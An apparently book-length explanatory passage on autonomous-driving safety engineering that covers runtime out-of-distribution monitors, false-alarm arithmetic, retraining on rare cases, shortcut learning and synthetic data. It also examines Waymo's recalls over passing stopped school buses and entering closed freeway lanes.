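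### Addressing foreseeable misuse

The standard covers misuse that designers can reasonably foresee, but not deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which it calls feature abuse. This distinction matters to the fog team if the company also sells its pedestrian detector as a braking assistant for ordinary cars. Some drivers will trust the assistant too much and look at their phones. The company can foresee this, so telling drivers in the manual to watch the road is a weak safeguard.

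A stronger measure is a camera that watches the driver's eyes and sounds a warning when the driver looks away from the road. It will sometimes warn attentive drivers, and some of them will cover the camera. It may also rely on a neural network with edge cases of its own, like the gaze network that Fahmy and colleagues examined.

Passengers can misuse a driverless taxi. Someone who loses patience with a stopped car may climb out into moving traffic. Locking the doors would prevent that, but it could trap the passenger in rising water. A spoken warning is less effective, but it avoids this danger.

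### Runtime monitors

A restriction usually relies on a forecast or a map. A runtime monitor uses what the sensors record during the trip, so it could respond to a burst water main that no weather service predicted. A typical monitor for camera images works as follows:

1. **Score.** The monitor calculates a number for each image. In out-of-distribution detection, the number measures how much the image differs from the training data. For instance, engineers can train a second network to compress ordinary images and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the difference between the image $x$ and the rebuilt version $\hat{x}$ can serve as the score: $s(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$.
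2. **Threshold.** The team chooses a limit $\tau$, such as the score that only 1 per cent of ordinary images exceed. A lower limit catches more problems and raises more false alarms.
3. **Response.** If $s(x) > \tau$, perhaps in several images in a row, the car slows down, asks for help or stops.

Borg and colleagues used out-of-distribution detection in SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. SMIRK recognises pedestrians with YOLO, a widely used type of neural network that finds and labels objects in a single pass over the image. The team chose a very small ODD and relied on the out-of-distribution detector to flag unfamiliar inputs within it. They published the full *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It follows AMLAS, a University of York method with six stages and 34 pieces of evidence,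 and was large even for such a small ODD.

Borg and colleagues found that simulated training data particularly limits the validity of negative examples, which for SMIRK are scenes without a pedestrian. A simulator contains only the objects that somebody has built, so it may lack the statues, posters and coats on hangers found on real streets. A monitor tested in simulation will therefore probably show a lower false-alarm rate than it would on real streets.

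They also argue that tests should cover the whole braking system, because testing the network alone misses many safety violations. Timing is one reason. A car travelling at 40 mph needs about 49 metres to stop on the braking assumptions used above, and more on a wet road. A monitor that recognises a flood 30 metres ahead would score well on a set of photographs, but the car would not be able to stop before reaching the water.

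When a monitor flags a detection as doubtful, the right response depends on what the system does. In an emergency braking system, ignoring the detection could leave a real person unprotected, while braking could cause a crash when no one is there. Ignoring it is easier to defend in a braking assistant such as SMIRK than in a driverless taxi, because the assistant's driver is still supposed to be watching the road.

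When a team already knows what triggers a weakness, it could monitor for that trigger directly. For fog, it could estimate visibility from the contrast of lane markings at known distances. This may work better than a general alarm for unfamiliar images, because retraining on fog can stop the alarm from going off even when the model still misses detections. The direct monitor would keep working after retraining, but it would not catch triggers that nobody had identified.

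#### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if the condition is rare. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 road segments, and 0.2 per cent of them are flooded. The monitor catches 95 per cent of the flooded segments and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flooded** | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| **Not flooded** | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
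| **Total** | 1,188 | 98,812 | 100,000 |

The monitor misses 10 flooded segments, and 998 of its 1,188 alarms, or 84 per cent, are false. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a segment is flooded after an alarm is

$$P(\text{flood} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.002}{0.95 \times 0.002 + 0.01 \times 0.998} \approx 0.16$$

Raising the catch rate to 99 per cent would leave only 2 floods undetected, but 83 per cent of alarms would still be false. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would lower that share to about 34 per cent.

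The team could also switch the monitor on only during heavy rain. Suppose 5,000 of the segments fall in such periods, including 180 of the 200 flooded ones. The monitor catches 171 and raises about 48 false alarms, so only 22 per cent of its alarms are false. But the cars enter 29 flooded segments instead of 10, because 20 of them occur while the monitor is off.

A monitor can be useful even if a high share of its alarms are false, depending on how dangerous an unnecessary stop is. If driving into a flood injures someone one time in 50, the 190 correct alarms prevent about 3.8 injuries. The car stops 1,188 times in total, so the monitor reduces injuries overall if fewer than about one stop in 310 injures someone. False alarms also reduce availability. If each one delays a trip by two minutes, the delays total about 33 hours.

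### When a safe stop isn't safe

That calculation treats every stop as a separate event, but a storm can stop many cars at once. Most of the alarms may then be correct, and the problem is where the cars stop and how many need help.

Waymo's cars met floodwater again in San Francisco on 18 November 2026. At about 10:20 a.m., water was spouting from manhole covers and had flooded two lanes of Oak Street. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use. A passenger elsewhere wrote that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half. He could no longer reach customer support and guessed that too many people were calling.

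Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m., after the problems on Oak Street began.

For the person inside the car, stopping before the water is much better than what happened in San Antonio. But it moves part of the risk to other people, who may have to drive through deeper water to get around the car. An ambulance could get stuck behind it. The best place to stop also depends on the hazard. A car park that is a good refuge from fog may be a bad place to stop in a flood, as Knudsen found in Atlanta.

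A company can prepare for this by marking stopping places on its maps for each kind of hazard and taking cars off the road before a storm. In the earlier queue example, withdrawing half of the 200 taxis would cut requests for help from 2,000 to 1,000 an hour, which the twenty assistants could handle. The company would have to withdraw them before the streets flooded, accepting that on some days the rain would turn out to be harmless and the taxis could have kept running.

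## Can more data remove the weakness?

Keeping the taxis out of fog doesn't improve the detector. To do that, most teams look for more examples of the failure, add them to the training set and retrain. This often works, but it can shift the errors to other situations, and some weaknesses remain however much data the team adds.

### One turn of the data cycle

For the foggy crossing, the cycle looks like this:

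1. **Write a query.** The engineers describe the cases they want, using the trigger they have already established: people in dark coats at crossings, with visibility below 150 metres.
2. **Search the fleet's logs.** Software scans the recordings and returns candidates.
3. **Select and label.** People discard the wrong candidates and draw a box around every person in the rest.
4. **Split.** The team sets aside whole mornings for testing before anyone trains on them.
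5. **Retrain.** The remaining foggy images join the ordinary training set.
6. **Test.** The new version runs on the held-back mornings, and on ordinary driving to check for regressions. Any misses that remain become the next query.

Missed pedestrians are hard to search for, because a query for pedestrians in fog returns only those the detector found. The detector usually finds a pedestrian once the car is close enough, so engineers can look for people who first appear in the log at 15 metres on an open road, then label the earlier frames. They can also look for lidar returns on a crossing where the detector produced no box from the camera image.

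Finding rare scenes also takes a lot of driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a public dataset of such scenes. The team wrote rules to find categories such as pedestrians crossing in poor visibility and debris or floodwater on the road. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, the rules selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers rejected about 70 per cent of those, leaving 0.03 per cent of the driving. A company with a hundredth of the mileage would get about 20 miles from the same search, across all categories. Tech Brew reported that Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said less than 1 per cent of the company's fleet data is helpful.

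### Which recordings are worth labelling?

Labelling is expensive, so the team has to choose among the candidates.

**Similarity search** compares embeddings, as slice discovery does, to quickly find the images most similar to a known failure. The detector will already handle many of these images, because it can fail on one image and succeed on another that looks much the same. The search may also miss relevant cases, such as a man hidden by spray from a lorry.

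**Model uncertainty** picks out objects on which several models disagree. The team trains $N$ detectors from different random starting points and calculates the variance of their scores $s_j$ for the same object:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(s_j-\bar{s})^2$$

If five detectors give a faint figure scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the variance is 0.14. The variance is zero if they all give 0.9, but also if they all miss the figure and give 0, so this method doesn't find failures that the models share.

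**Rarity scores** measure how unusual an object is. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, developed one at Waymo. They take the list of numbers $x$ that describes an object inside the detector and calculate

$$r = -\log p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is high if the data contain many similar objects. To estimate $p$, they train a *normalising flow*, a network that learns a reversible mapping from the data to a simple bell-shaped distribution. If the mapping sends $x$ to $z$, then

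$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det\frac{dz}{dx}\right|$$

The last term corrects for how much the mapping stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. The method takes its numbers from inside the boxes the detector draws, so it can't score a person the detector has missed. The fog team would have to supply boxes for missed people from another source, such as the lidar.

#### Rare or merely hard

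Jiang and colleagues argue that a team should look for rare examples and ignore hard ones. A detector fails on a rare object, such as an oversized lorry, because the training set contained too few of them. It fails on a hard object because the input is ambiguous, such as when a car is almost hidden and returns only a few lidar points. More examples should help with the lorry but not with the hidden car. Disagreement between models picks up both kinds of object, so in one version of their method they first discarded objects that had 200 lidar points or fewer or were 50 metres or more away.

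In their experiment, a detector started with human labels for a tenth of the training recordings in a public Waymo dataset. Each selection method could then choose 1,268 further vehicles for people to label, about 3 per cent of the remainder. Vehicles over 7 metres, fewer than 4 per cent of the total, served as a known rare group:

| Selection method | Large vehicles among those selected |
|---|---|
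| Random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement between five detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, without hard objects | 24.6% |
| Rarity score | 30.6% |
| Rarity score, without hard objects | 31.9% |

With this method, average precision on large vehicles rose from 43.6 to about 57, a relative gain of 31 per cent. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed objects and false boxes. A detector trained with human labels for every object scored 60.2, and the method matched that score when the number of selected vehicles was doubled. In both the baseline and the improved version, a stronger offline model labelled the objects that people had not.

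Jiang and colleagues also selected the objects on which the detector had been most wrong or least confident. Surprisingly, this method scored 34.1 on large vehicles, slightly worse than random selection at 35.5. It mostly picked cases that no amount of training could fix, although collecting the worst errors is many teams' first instinct.

The experiment measured detection, not danger, and a long lorry is not necessarily dangerous. Labelling an object as hard to detect also doesn't make it safe to ignore. The car must still slow down for a half-hidden child, even if retraining won't help the model detect the child any sooner.

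The man in the fog may be both a rare case and a hard one. The case is rare because the training set had few foggy images. It is also hard because, in the thickest fog the team tested, he has very little contrast left at 60 metres. At 30 metres in the same fog he keeps 22 per cent of his contrast, so labelled images from that distance would probably be more useful.

### Giving rare cases more weight

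Even after a successful search, the new cases are a small part of the training set. Suppose 500 of the fog team's 100,000 images show fog. Training minimises the average error, to which the foggy images contribute only as half a per cent of the examples. *Reweighting* multiplies the error $\ell_i$ on each image by a weight $w_i$:

$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Giving foggy images a weight of 20 raises their share to about 9 per cent. *Oversampling* has nearly the same effect by showing the network each foggy image 20 times as often.

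Both methods have drawbacks. The network may memorise the 500 images, and a wrong label among them counts 20 times. Training it to fit the fog images more closely can also worsen its fit to clear-weather images, particularly if the network is small.

Reweighting can also make the detector see people who aren't there. Suppose one in ten faint upright shapes in fog is a person and the others are posts. If the team adds weight only to the people, a model that fits the reweighted data perfectly changes its probability for such a shape from $p = 0.1$ to

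$$p' = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p} = \frac{20 \times 0.1}{20 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 0.69$$

The car would then brake for posts. To prevent this, the team also needs to collect foggy scenes without people and give them the same weight.

### When one misleading cue replaces another

Models often rely on a *shortcut*, a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't part of that answer. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a team removes one shortcut and leaves another. They pasted each car onto a background with a second object beside it, and trained a classifier to tell city cars, such as saloons, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95 per cent of the cars had a matching background and 95 per cent had a matching object, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country one.

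The table shows each model's accuracy on images like those in training, and how many percentage points it loses when one cue is misleading:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Misleading background | Misleading object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 |
| Reweighted by background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 |
| Reweighted by object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 |
| Reweighted by both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 |

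Correcting for the background more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by a misleading object, and correcting for the object doubled the drop caused by a misleading background. Correcting for both made both drops smaller but lowered ordinary accuracy by 6 points. Another method discards images until every combination of cues is equally common. Its ordinary accuracy fell to 71.1 per cent, probably because only about 1 per cent of the training images remain.

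Larger datasets did not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues found that many training photographs of cartons had a watermark, and that classifiers had learned to associate the two. Adding a watermark to other photographs lowered accuracy by an average of 10.7 points across the models they tested. Even a model trained on two billion images was affected, possibly because its extra carton photographs also had watermarks.

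#### Why fixing one cue can hurt

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers an explanation using a simple model in which cues add up. In a version for the pedestrian detector, with invented numbers, a person's outline adds 3 points. Nearby crossing stripes add 4, and their absence subtracts 4. A street lamp adds 2, and its absence subtracts 2. The detector reports a person if the total is above zero.

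| Person's position | Both shortcuts in use | Lamp shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|
| On the stripes, under a lamp | 9 | 7 |
| On the stripes, no lamp | 5 | 7 |
| Away from the stripes, under a lamp | 1 | −1 |
| Away from the stripes, no lamp | −3 | −1 |

Removing the lamp shortcut improves the worst score from −3 to −1. But the detector now misses people who are under a lamp and away from the stripes. It used to find them only because the outline and the lamp together outweighed the missing stripes. If the team also removes the stripes shortcut, every score is 3 and the detector finds everyone.

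Alavi proves that in this kind of model, accuracy in the worst group never falls as the team removes more shortcuts, although it can fall in other groups. Experiments on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, showed the same pattern. Removing the background shortcut raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5 to 93.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy for birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent. Removing both shortcuts raised accuracy in the worst group to 98.2 per cent.

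Improving a model's performance on its worst group can reduce safety overall if performance on a more common group drops. If people under lamps are a thousand times as common as people in the dark, a small loss in the first group can outweigh a large gain in the second. A safety team therefore needs to measure results for each group and weight them by how often the system encounters that group.

Teams also need to know which shortcuts exist. Li and colleagues' method, which trains a separate final layer for each known cue, reduced all the losses at once, but it can't correct for a cue that nobody has identified. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that the usual tests only confirm that a model avoids the shortcuts researchers already know.

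### Staged and generated scenes

If the logs contain too few cases, a team can stage them, as Waymo did with school buses in Austin. The fog team could pay people in dark coats to walk across a test track. The labels would be reliable because the team would know exactly where everyone was. But with only ten walkers and one track, the detector might learn to recognise the track instead of the pedestrians.

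Generative models can produce much more variety. The clearest gain for a single known weakness comes from *M4World* (2026) and involves trucks carrying large trees. Branches hide almost the whole truck from behind, and hundreds of thousands of hours of driving contained fewer than five clips of such a truck. *M4World* adapted a video generator to those clips, produced 500 ten-second videos and added them to 50,000 real clips. The detector's recall, the share of such trucks it found, rose from 1.0 to 69.7 per cent. Its average precision on ordinary objects barely changed, from 66.7 to 66.8.

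That is a large improvement with little apparent downside. But the test contained only 99 labelled boxes, probably showing a handful of trucks, so the boxes amount to far fewer than 99 independent tests. The detector still missed three boxes in ten.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, went a step further and measured driving. Their generator takes real front-camera video of rare events and adds the side and rear views that a self-driving car's other cameras would have recorded. They tested Nvidia's Alpamayo R1, a driving model that reasons about the scene in words, on 53 rare events in a simulator:

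- Without further training, it collided in 59 per cent of cases on average.
- After training on 10,000 randomly chosen drives, it collided in 11 per cent.
- With real multi-camera recordings of rare events added, it had no collisions.
- With generated views in place of the real side cameras, it also had none.

The generated views were therefore about as useful as real ones in this test. But most of the improvement came from the random drives, perhaps because they adapted the model to the simulator. When Liu and colleagues added rare scenes from Waymo's dataset, the model scored better with cyclists, unusual vehicles and roadworks, but collisions at complex intersections rose from zero to 12.5 per cent. Judging from the percentages, this was probably one event in eight, so the rise may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the Waymo data having few of the intersections with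 cones or human traffic directors that were common in their own data.

In *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that adding all available synthetic data often makes a driving model worse. They group scenes by type, test the model on each group, and add more synthetic scenes where it does badly. After each round of training, they estimate which groups benefited and adjust the mixture. This used fewer synthetic scenes and gave better results on a driving benchmark.

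Other work has shown what generators can produce without measuring whether the output makes driving safer. *Cosmos 3* (2026) includes a dataset of rare driving scenes, such as encounters with emergency vehicles, that Nvidia generated from written prompts. The dataset uses only nine maps and eight pedestrian models, so its thousands of videos may be less varied than one would expect from their number.

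In February 2026, Waymo presented a simulator built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating interactive worlds (Waymo, 2026). The simulator can produce camera and lidar data from a written description of a scene or from ordinary dashcam video. One demonstration showed furniture floating in a flooded suburban street. Two months later, the empty Waymo in San Antonio drove into a flood. Being able to simulate floods evidently didn't guarantee a safe response to a real one. Waymo hasn't said whether it used such scenes for training, so the accident doesn't show that they are useless.

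None of these projects measured crashes on public roads. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that a generator steered towards dangerous scenes can produce physically implausible ones, and that improvement on those scenes may not reduce real risk. It adds that the field has no standard way to measure how generated data affects driving safety.

### Collecting cases or training models to reason

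Some developers think collecting cases is the wrong approach. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, compared it to trying to catch every creature in Pokémon. He told Tech Brew that new situations keep appearing however many a company collects. In his view, a 16-year-old with six hours of lessons can cope with them by reasoning, and he wants cars to do the same with far less data. Schmidt and colleagues also argue that handling corner cases one by one doesn't scale, but they propose detecting when an input lies outside the training data.

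The case for collecting more data is strongest when a team already knows about the weakness. Self-driving cars have had trouble with school buses, for example, which are common enough that nobody needs an infinite list of situations to find the problem. A data cycle starts from a known failure like this, while Olson's argument is mainly about situations nobody has anticipated, which ISO's scheme classes as unknown and hazardous. The two approaches can also work together, because a reasoning model can train on collected cases.

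The available results don't clearly favour either side. For their dataset, Xu and colleagues asked people to rate three possible paths through each rare scene from 0 to 10, mainly for safety, legality and reaction time. A model scores well if its path is close to a highly rated one. Three models that reasoned in words scored 7.56, 7.74 and 7.99, while two that didn't scored 7.72 and 7.78. The best model reasoned, but it had also trained with this score as its reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Training a baseline on the rare scenes also had a small effect, raising its score from 7.14 to 7.22.

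These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The scoring also compares planned paths with human ratings, without testing what happens when the car follows those paths. In Liu and colleagues' simulator, where the car's choices did affect what happened next, Alpamayo R1 collided frequently before the extra training, despite its reasoning.

Reasoning should help most when the sensor data don't contain the answer. Schmidt and colleagues give the example of slowing down near parked cars because a child might step out. A better detector would not help there, because the cars hide the child. Slowing down in fog because the sensors can't detect objects far enough ahead depends on the same kind of knowledge. But a company that relies on such reasoning still has to test it at foggy crossings, with as many failure-free runs as it would need after any other repair.

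### When more data helps

To remove a weakness, new data has to contain what actually triggers it. In the fog team's experiment, dark coats caused most of the extra misses and dawn light caused few. If 30 per cent of people at dawn wear dark coats, only 300 of 1,000 recordings of people at dawn will be useful. Generated data can also lack the intended change. When Alavi used an image generator to change backgrounds, only 14 to 43 per cent of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the type of background. Accuracy in the worst group of bird photographs reached 78.9 per cent with these edits, compared with 98.0 per cent with exact edits.

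Labels have to be reliable, and they are least likely to be reliable for rare cases. Jiang and colleagues found mislabelled boxes among the objects with the highest rarity scores. A few errors can undo much of the improvement from new data. In Alavi's bird experiment, removing only the background shortcut brought accuracy on the worst group to 93.4 per cent, but it fell to 63.4 per cent when 5 per cent of the edited images showed the wrong kind of bird for their label. An audit of 50 images was enough to identify the faulty type of edit, since all 50 were wrong.

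When a pedestrian is faint in fog, labellers can find them in a later frame, when the car is closer, and trace them back to the earlier frames. They shouldn't draw a box in frames with no visible sign of the pedestrian, because that trains the detector to report people in empty fog.

The **sensors** also have to record enough information to tell a person from the background. The team can test for this before paying for more data by training on increasing numbers of foggy images and measuring the miss rate on held-back mornings each time. With invented results:

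| Foggy training images | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12% |
| 2,000 | 9% |
| 4,000 | 7.5% |
| 8,000 | 6.75% |

Each doubling brings half the improvement of the one before. These figures fit the curve $6 + 6000/n$, where $n$ is the number of images, so the miss rate would approach 6 per cent and never fall to the team's limit of 5. The cause could be the camera, wrong labels or a network that is too small. The team can check the labels, train a larger network, and show people the images the detector still gets wrong. If the larger network does no better and people can't find the man either, the team needs a different sensor or a lower speed in fog.

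## Why do fixes fail? Stopped school buses and closed freeway lanes

Waymo has twice released software to correct a dangerous behaviour, and both times its cars did it again. An update in November 2025 was meant to stop them driving past stopped school buses, and one in June 2026 was meant to keep them out of closed freeway lanes. Waymo, the regulators and outside critics give different accounts of these cases, and the critics have seen only part of the evidence.

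### School buses: Waymo's account

When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes its red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers must stop and wait until the bus has finished, because children may be crossing the road.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses. Its software had long included a feature to keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With this version, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped or was slowing down for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

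According to Waymo, the feature had been harmless with the old prediction method, so the failure came from combining it with the new one. Tests of the new method alone could have shown better predictions without revealing the failure.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September its monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events, found the behaviour and wrote a fix. The company installed the correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule, and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

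The December recall added no new software, since the remedy in the recall report is the November update that the cars already had. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* counts the update and the recall as separate failed attempts, but the recall report describes only one repair. Waymo may have made other changes that it didn't publish.

#### Did the problem start with the August release?

No incident in the public filings is dated before 20 August. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. These dates fit Waymo's claim that the release caused the problem, but they don't rule out earlier incidents.

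NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report about a Waymo in Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The car came out of a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side while students were getting off. NHTSA rated the likelihood of similar earlier incidents as high. It based this on its contact with Waymo and the fleet's mileage, about two million miles a week, and didn't identify an earlier case.

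The Atlanta incident also happened on 22 September, but it is unclear whether it is the one Waymo calls the first known event. NHTSA describes a car that stopped, while Waymo describes one that slowed to 5 mph.

Waymo's wording also does not rule out earlier incidents. It called the September event the first known one to result from this particular behaviour, which would exclude a car that passed a bus for some other reason. Its engineers were also studying "increased rates" of passing school buses, which suggests the earlier rate may not have been zero.

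The best check would be to compare autumn 2025 with the previous spring, when the cars ran older software. Comparing September with August would be less useful because schools are closed for much of the summer. The school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on all its buses by then, but neither it nor Waymo appears to have published such a comparison.

#### After the update

Most of the public counts come from those cameras. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the district has 519 buses and installed the cameras in 2024. Waymo told the district on 5 November that the software updates were in place. Five more violations had occurred by 20 November, although some of those cars may not yet have received the update.

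By late November the district had documented 19 incidents. In one, a car passed a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA's defects office, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had a fix, whether it would file a recall, and whether it would stop driving at school travel times, as the district wanted. Waymo kept driving. It said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

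In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and ran tests for four hours. In a statement quoted by Koopman, Waymo said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". So Waymo was probably also worried about whether its cars recognised the signals, though the defect in its recall report concerns the decision to move.

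The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said two or three more violations followed the tests. Waymo would have needed time to label the data, retrain its models and release a new version, so these violations don't show that the data were useless. By mid-January the district's total was 24 violations.

The public counts cover different things:

| Count | Who counted | What it covers |
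|---|---|---|
| 12 citations | Waymo | Citations it linked to the stated defect, 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| 19 incidents | Austin school district | Incidents documented by late November 2025 |
| 24 violations | Austin school district | Violations up to mid-January 2026 |
| 6 violations | Atlanta public schools | Violations there, without published dates |
| 8 citations | NHTSA | Austin citations that it listed in November 2026 |

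Waymo's count of 12 may be lower than the district's 19 because it leaves out incidents after 14 November, incidents without a citation, or incidents that Waymo attributed to another cause. It is unclear why NHTSA lists only eight citations.

If the 19 incidents include the five from after Waymo's letter, the district recorded 14 in the roughly seven weeks between the wide release and 5 November, or two a week. It recorded another five between 20 November and mid-January, or one a week if schools were open for about five of those weeks. The numbers are small, but violations seem to have continued at a lower rate.

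#### Does the explanation fit the videos?

Koopman argues that Waymo's stated cause doesn't match the recordings. In many of them, he writes, the car didn't visibly stop or even slow down, so it can't have stopped and then moved to get out of the way. In one, the car stopped only when it was almost past the bus. The cars that stopped and then continued generally didn't move in a way that would have cleared a path. A bus with its arm out also isn't about to leave, so the cars had no reason to make way for it.

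Some of this is compatible with Waymo's account. The company also described cars that were still slowing down when they switched from stopping to proceeding, which could look like not stopping at all. A car that wrongly predicts that a bus is about to leave might also move unnecessarily to let it go. But Waymo's account doesn't explain the cars that never slowed down. Hafezizadeh also described some cars that treated the bus like a stop sign and others that didn't stop before passing it.

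Waymo may have known about other causes. It wrote that the November update included further improvements to how the car behaves around stopped school buses, but did not say what they were. The recall report could therefore describe one defect accurately and leave out others.

Koopman also suspects that the problem came from a switch to *end-to-end learning*, in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. He expects such systems to drive well in ordinary conditions but to be hard to correct in edge cases. He presents this as speculation, and the recall report confirms only that the prediction method changed.

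#### The assistant who answered "No"

At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather, an empty Waymo in Austin met an oncoming school bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the incident from video in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

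The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's arms were still out. No crash occurred.

The defect in the recall report doesn't explain this incident. The car stopped correctly and, as far as the account shows, moved because a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB hasn't determined why the assistant was wrong. The wording may have contributed because it combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Four human drivers had passed the bus by the time the assistant answered, which could have made the bus look inactive.

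A human fallback can add a noticeable number of errors even if it is usually right. Suppose a fleet asks for help at 2,000 stopped buses a month and assistants wrongly send the car on once in 200 requests. That makes ten violations a month. If the car needs the same answer from two assistants, and they make mistakes independently, there is only one violation every 20 months. But two people's mistakes won't be independent if they are looking at the same dark or blurry video. A safer rule would keep the car stopped whenever its own software detects flashing lights, whatever an assistant answers, although a false detection could then block the road.

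#### "Most incidents came after the fix"

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall remedy worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The agency will examine their causes. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), a blog post about the filing, notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential and quotes Waymo's response that it has had no citations since March.

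These claims can both be true. The update didn't remove the problem, but it may have made incidents less frequent, because the period after the update is much longer than the period before. Suppose there were 18 incidents in the nine weeks between the wide release and the end of the update, and 27 in the following 36 weeks of school. Then 60 per cent of the incidents came after the update, but the weekly rate fell from 2 to 0.75. If most of the 27 happened before March, Waymo's statement would also fit these numbers.

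In Austin, where every bus has a camera, a lack of citations is better evidence that no violations occurred than it is in places where a police officer has to see the violation. Incidents can still happen without a citation, as Waymo's first known one did.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo described how the freeway problem began in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). One car drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five did the same on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars detect closures and respond to them better.

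Those measures didn't prevent the next failure. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into a closed lane from the lane beside it. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could find the root causes, and decided on 8 June to conduct a recall.

Waymo attributed the May entries to cars putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Its "and/or" wording leaves unclear how many of the seven cars had each problem. Better perception would help a car that doesn't recognise the closure, but a car that sees the cones and drives between them to avoid something else needs different priorities.

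The June update addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help. It began installing the update on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

#### The autumn entries

Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

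California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It said the Burlingame entries had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). To return to the freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions. It called the episodes largely isolated, but also stopped driverless freeway rides in other states.

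Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November. It was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The June recall covered construction zones, while the new one covers closed freeway lanes in general. Waymo may have decided that its first description was too narrow. It hasn't published a cause for the autumn entries, which could come from the same weaknesses as in May or from new ones.

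#### How many vehicles?

News reports give different figures for these recalls, partly because Waymo filed several in a year:

| Recall | Vehicles | Driving system |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 5th generation |
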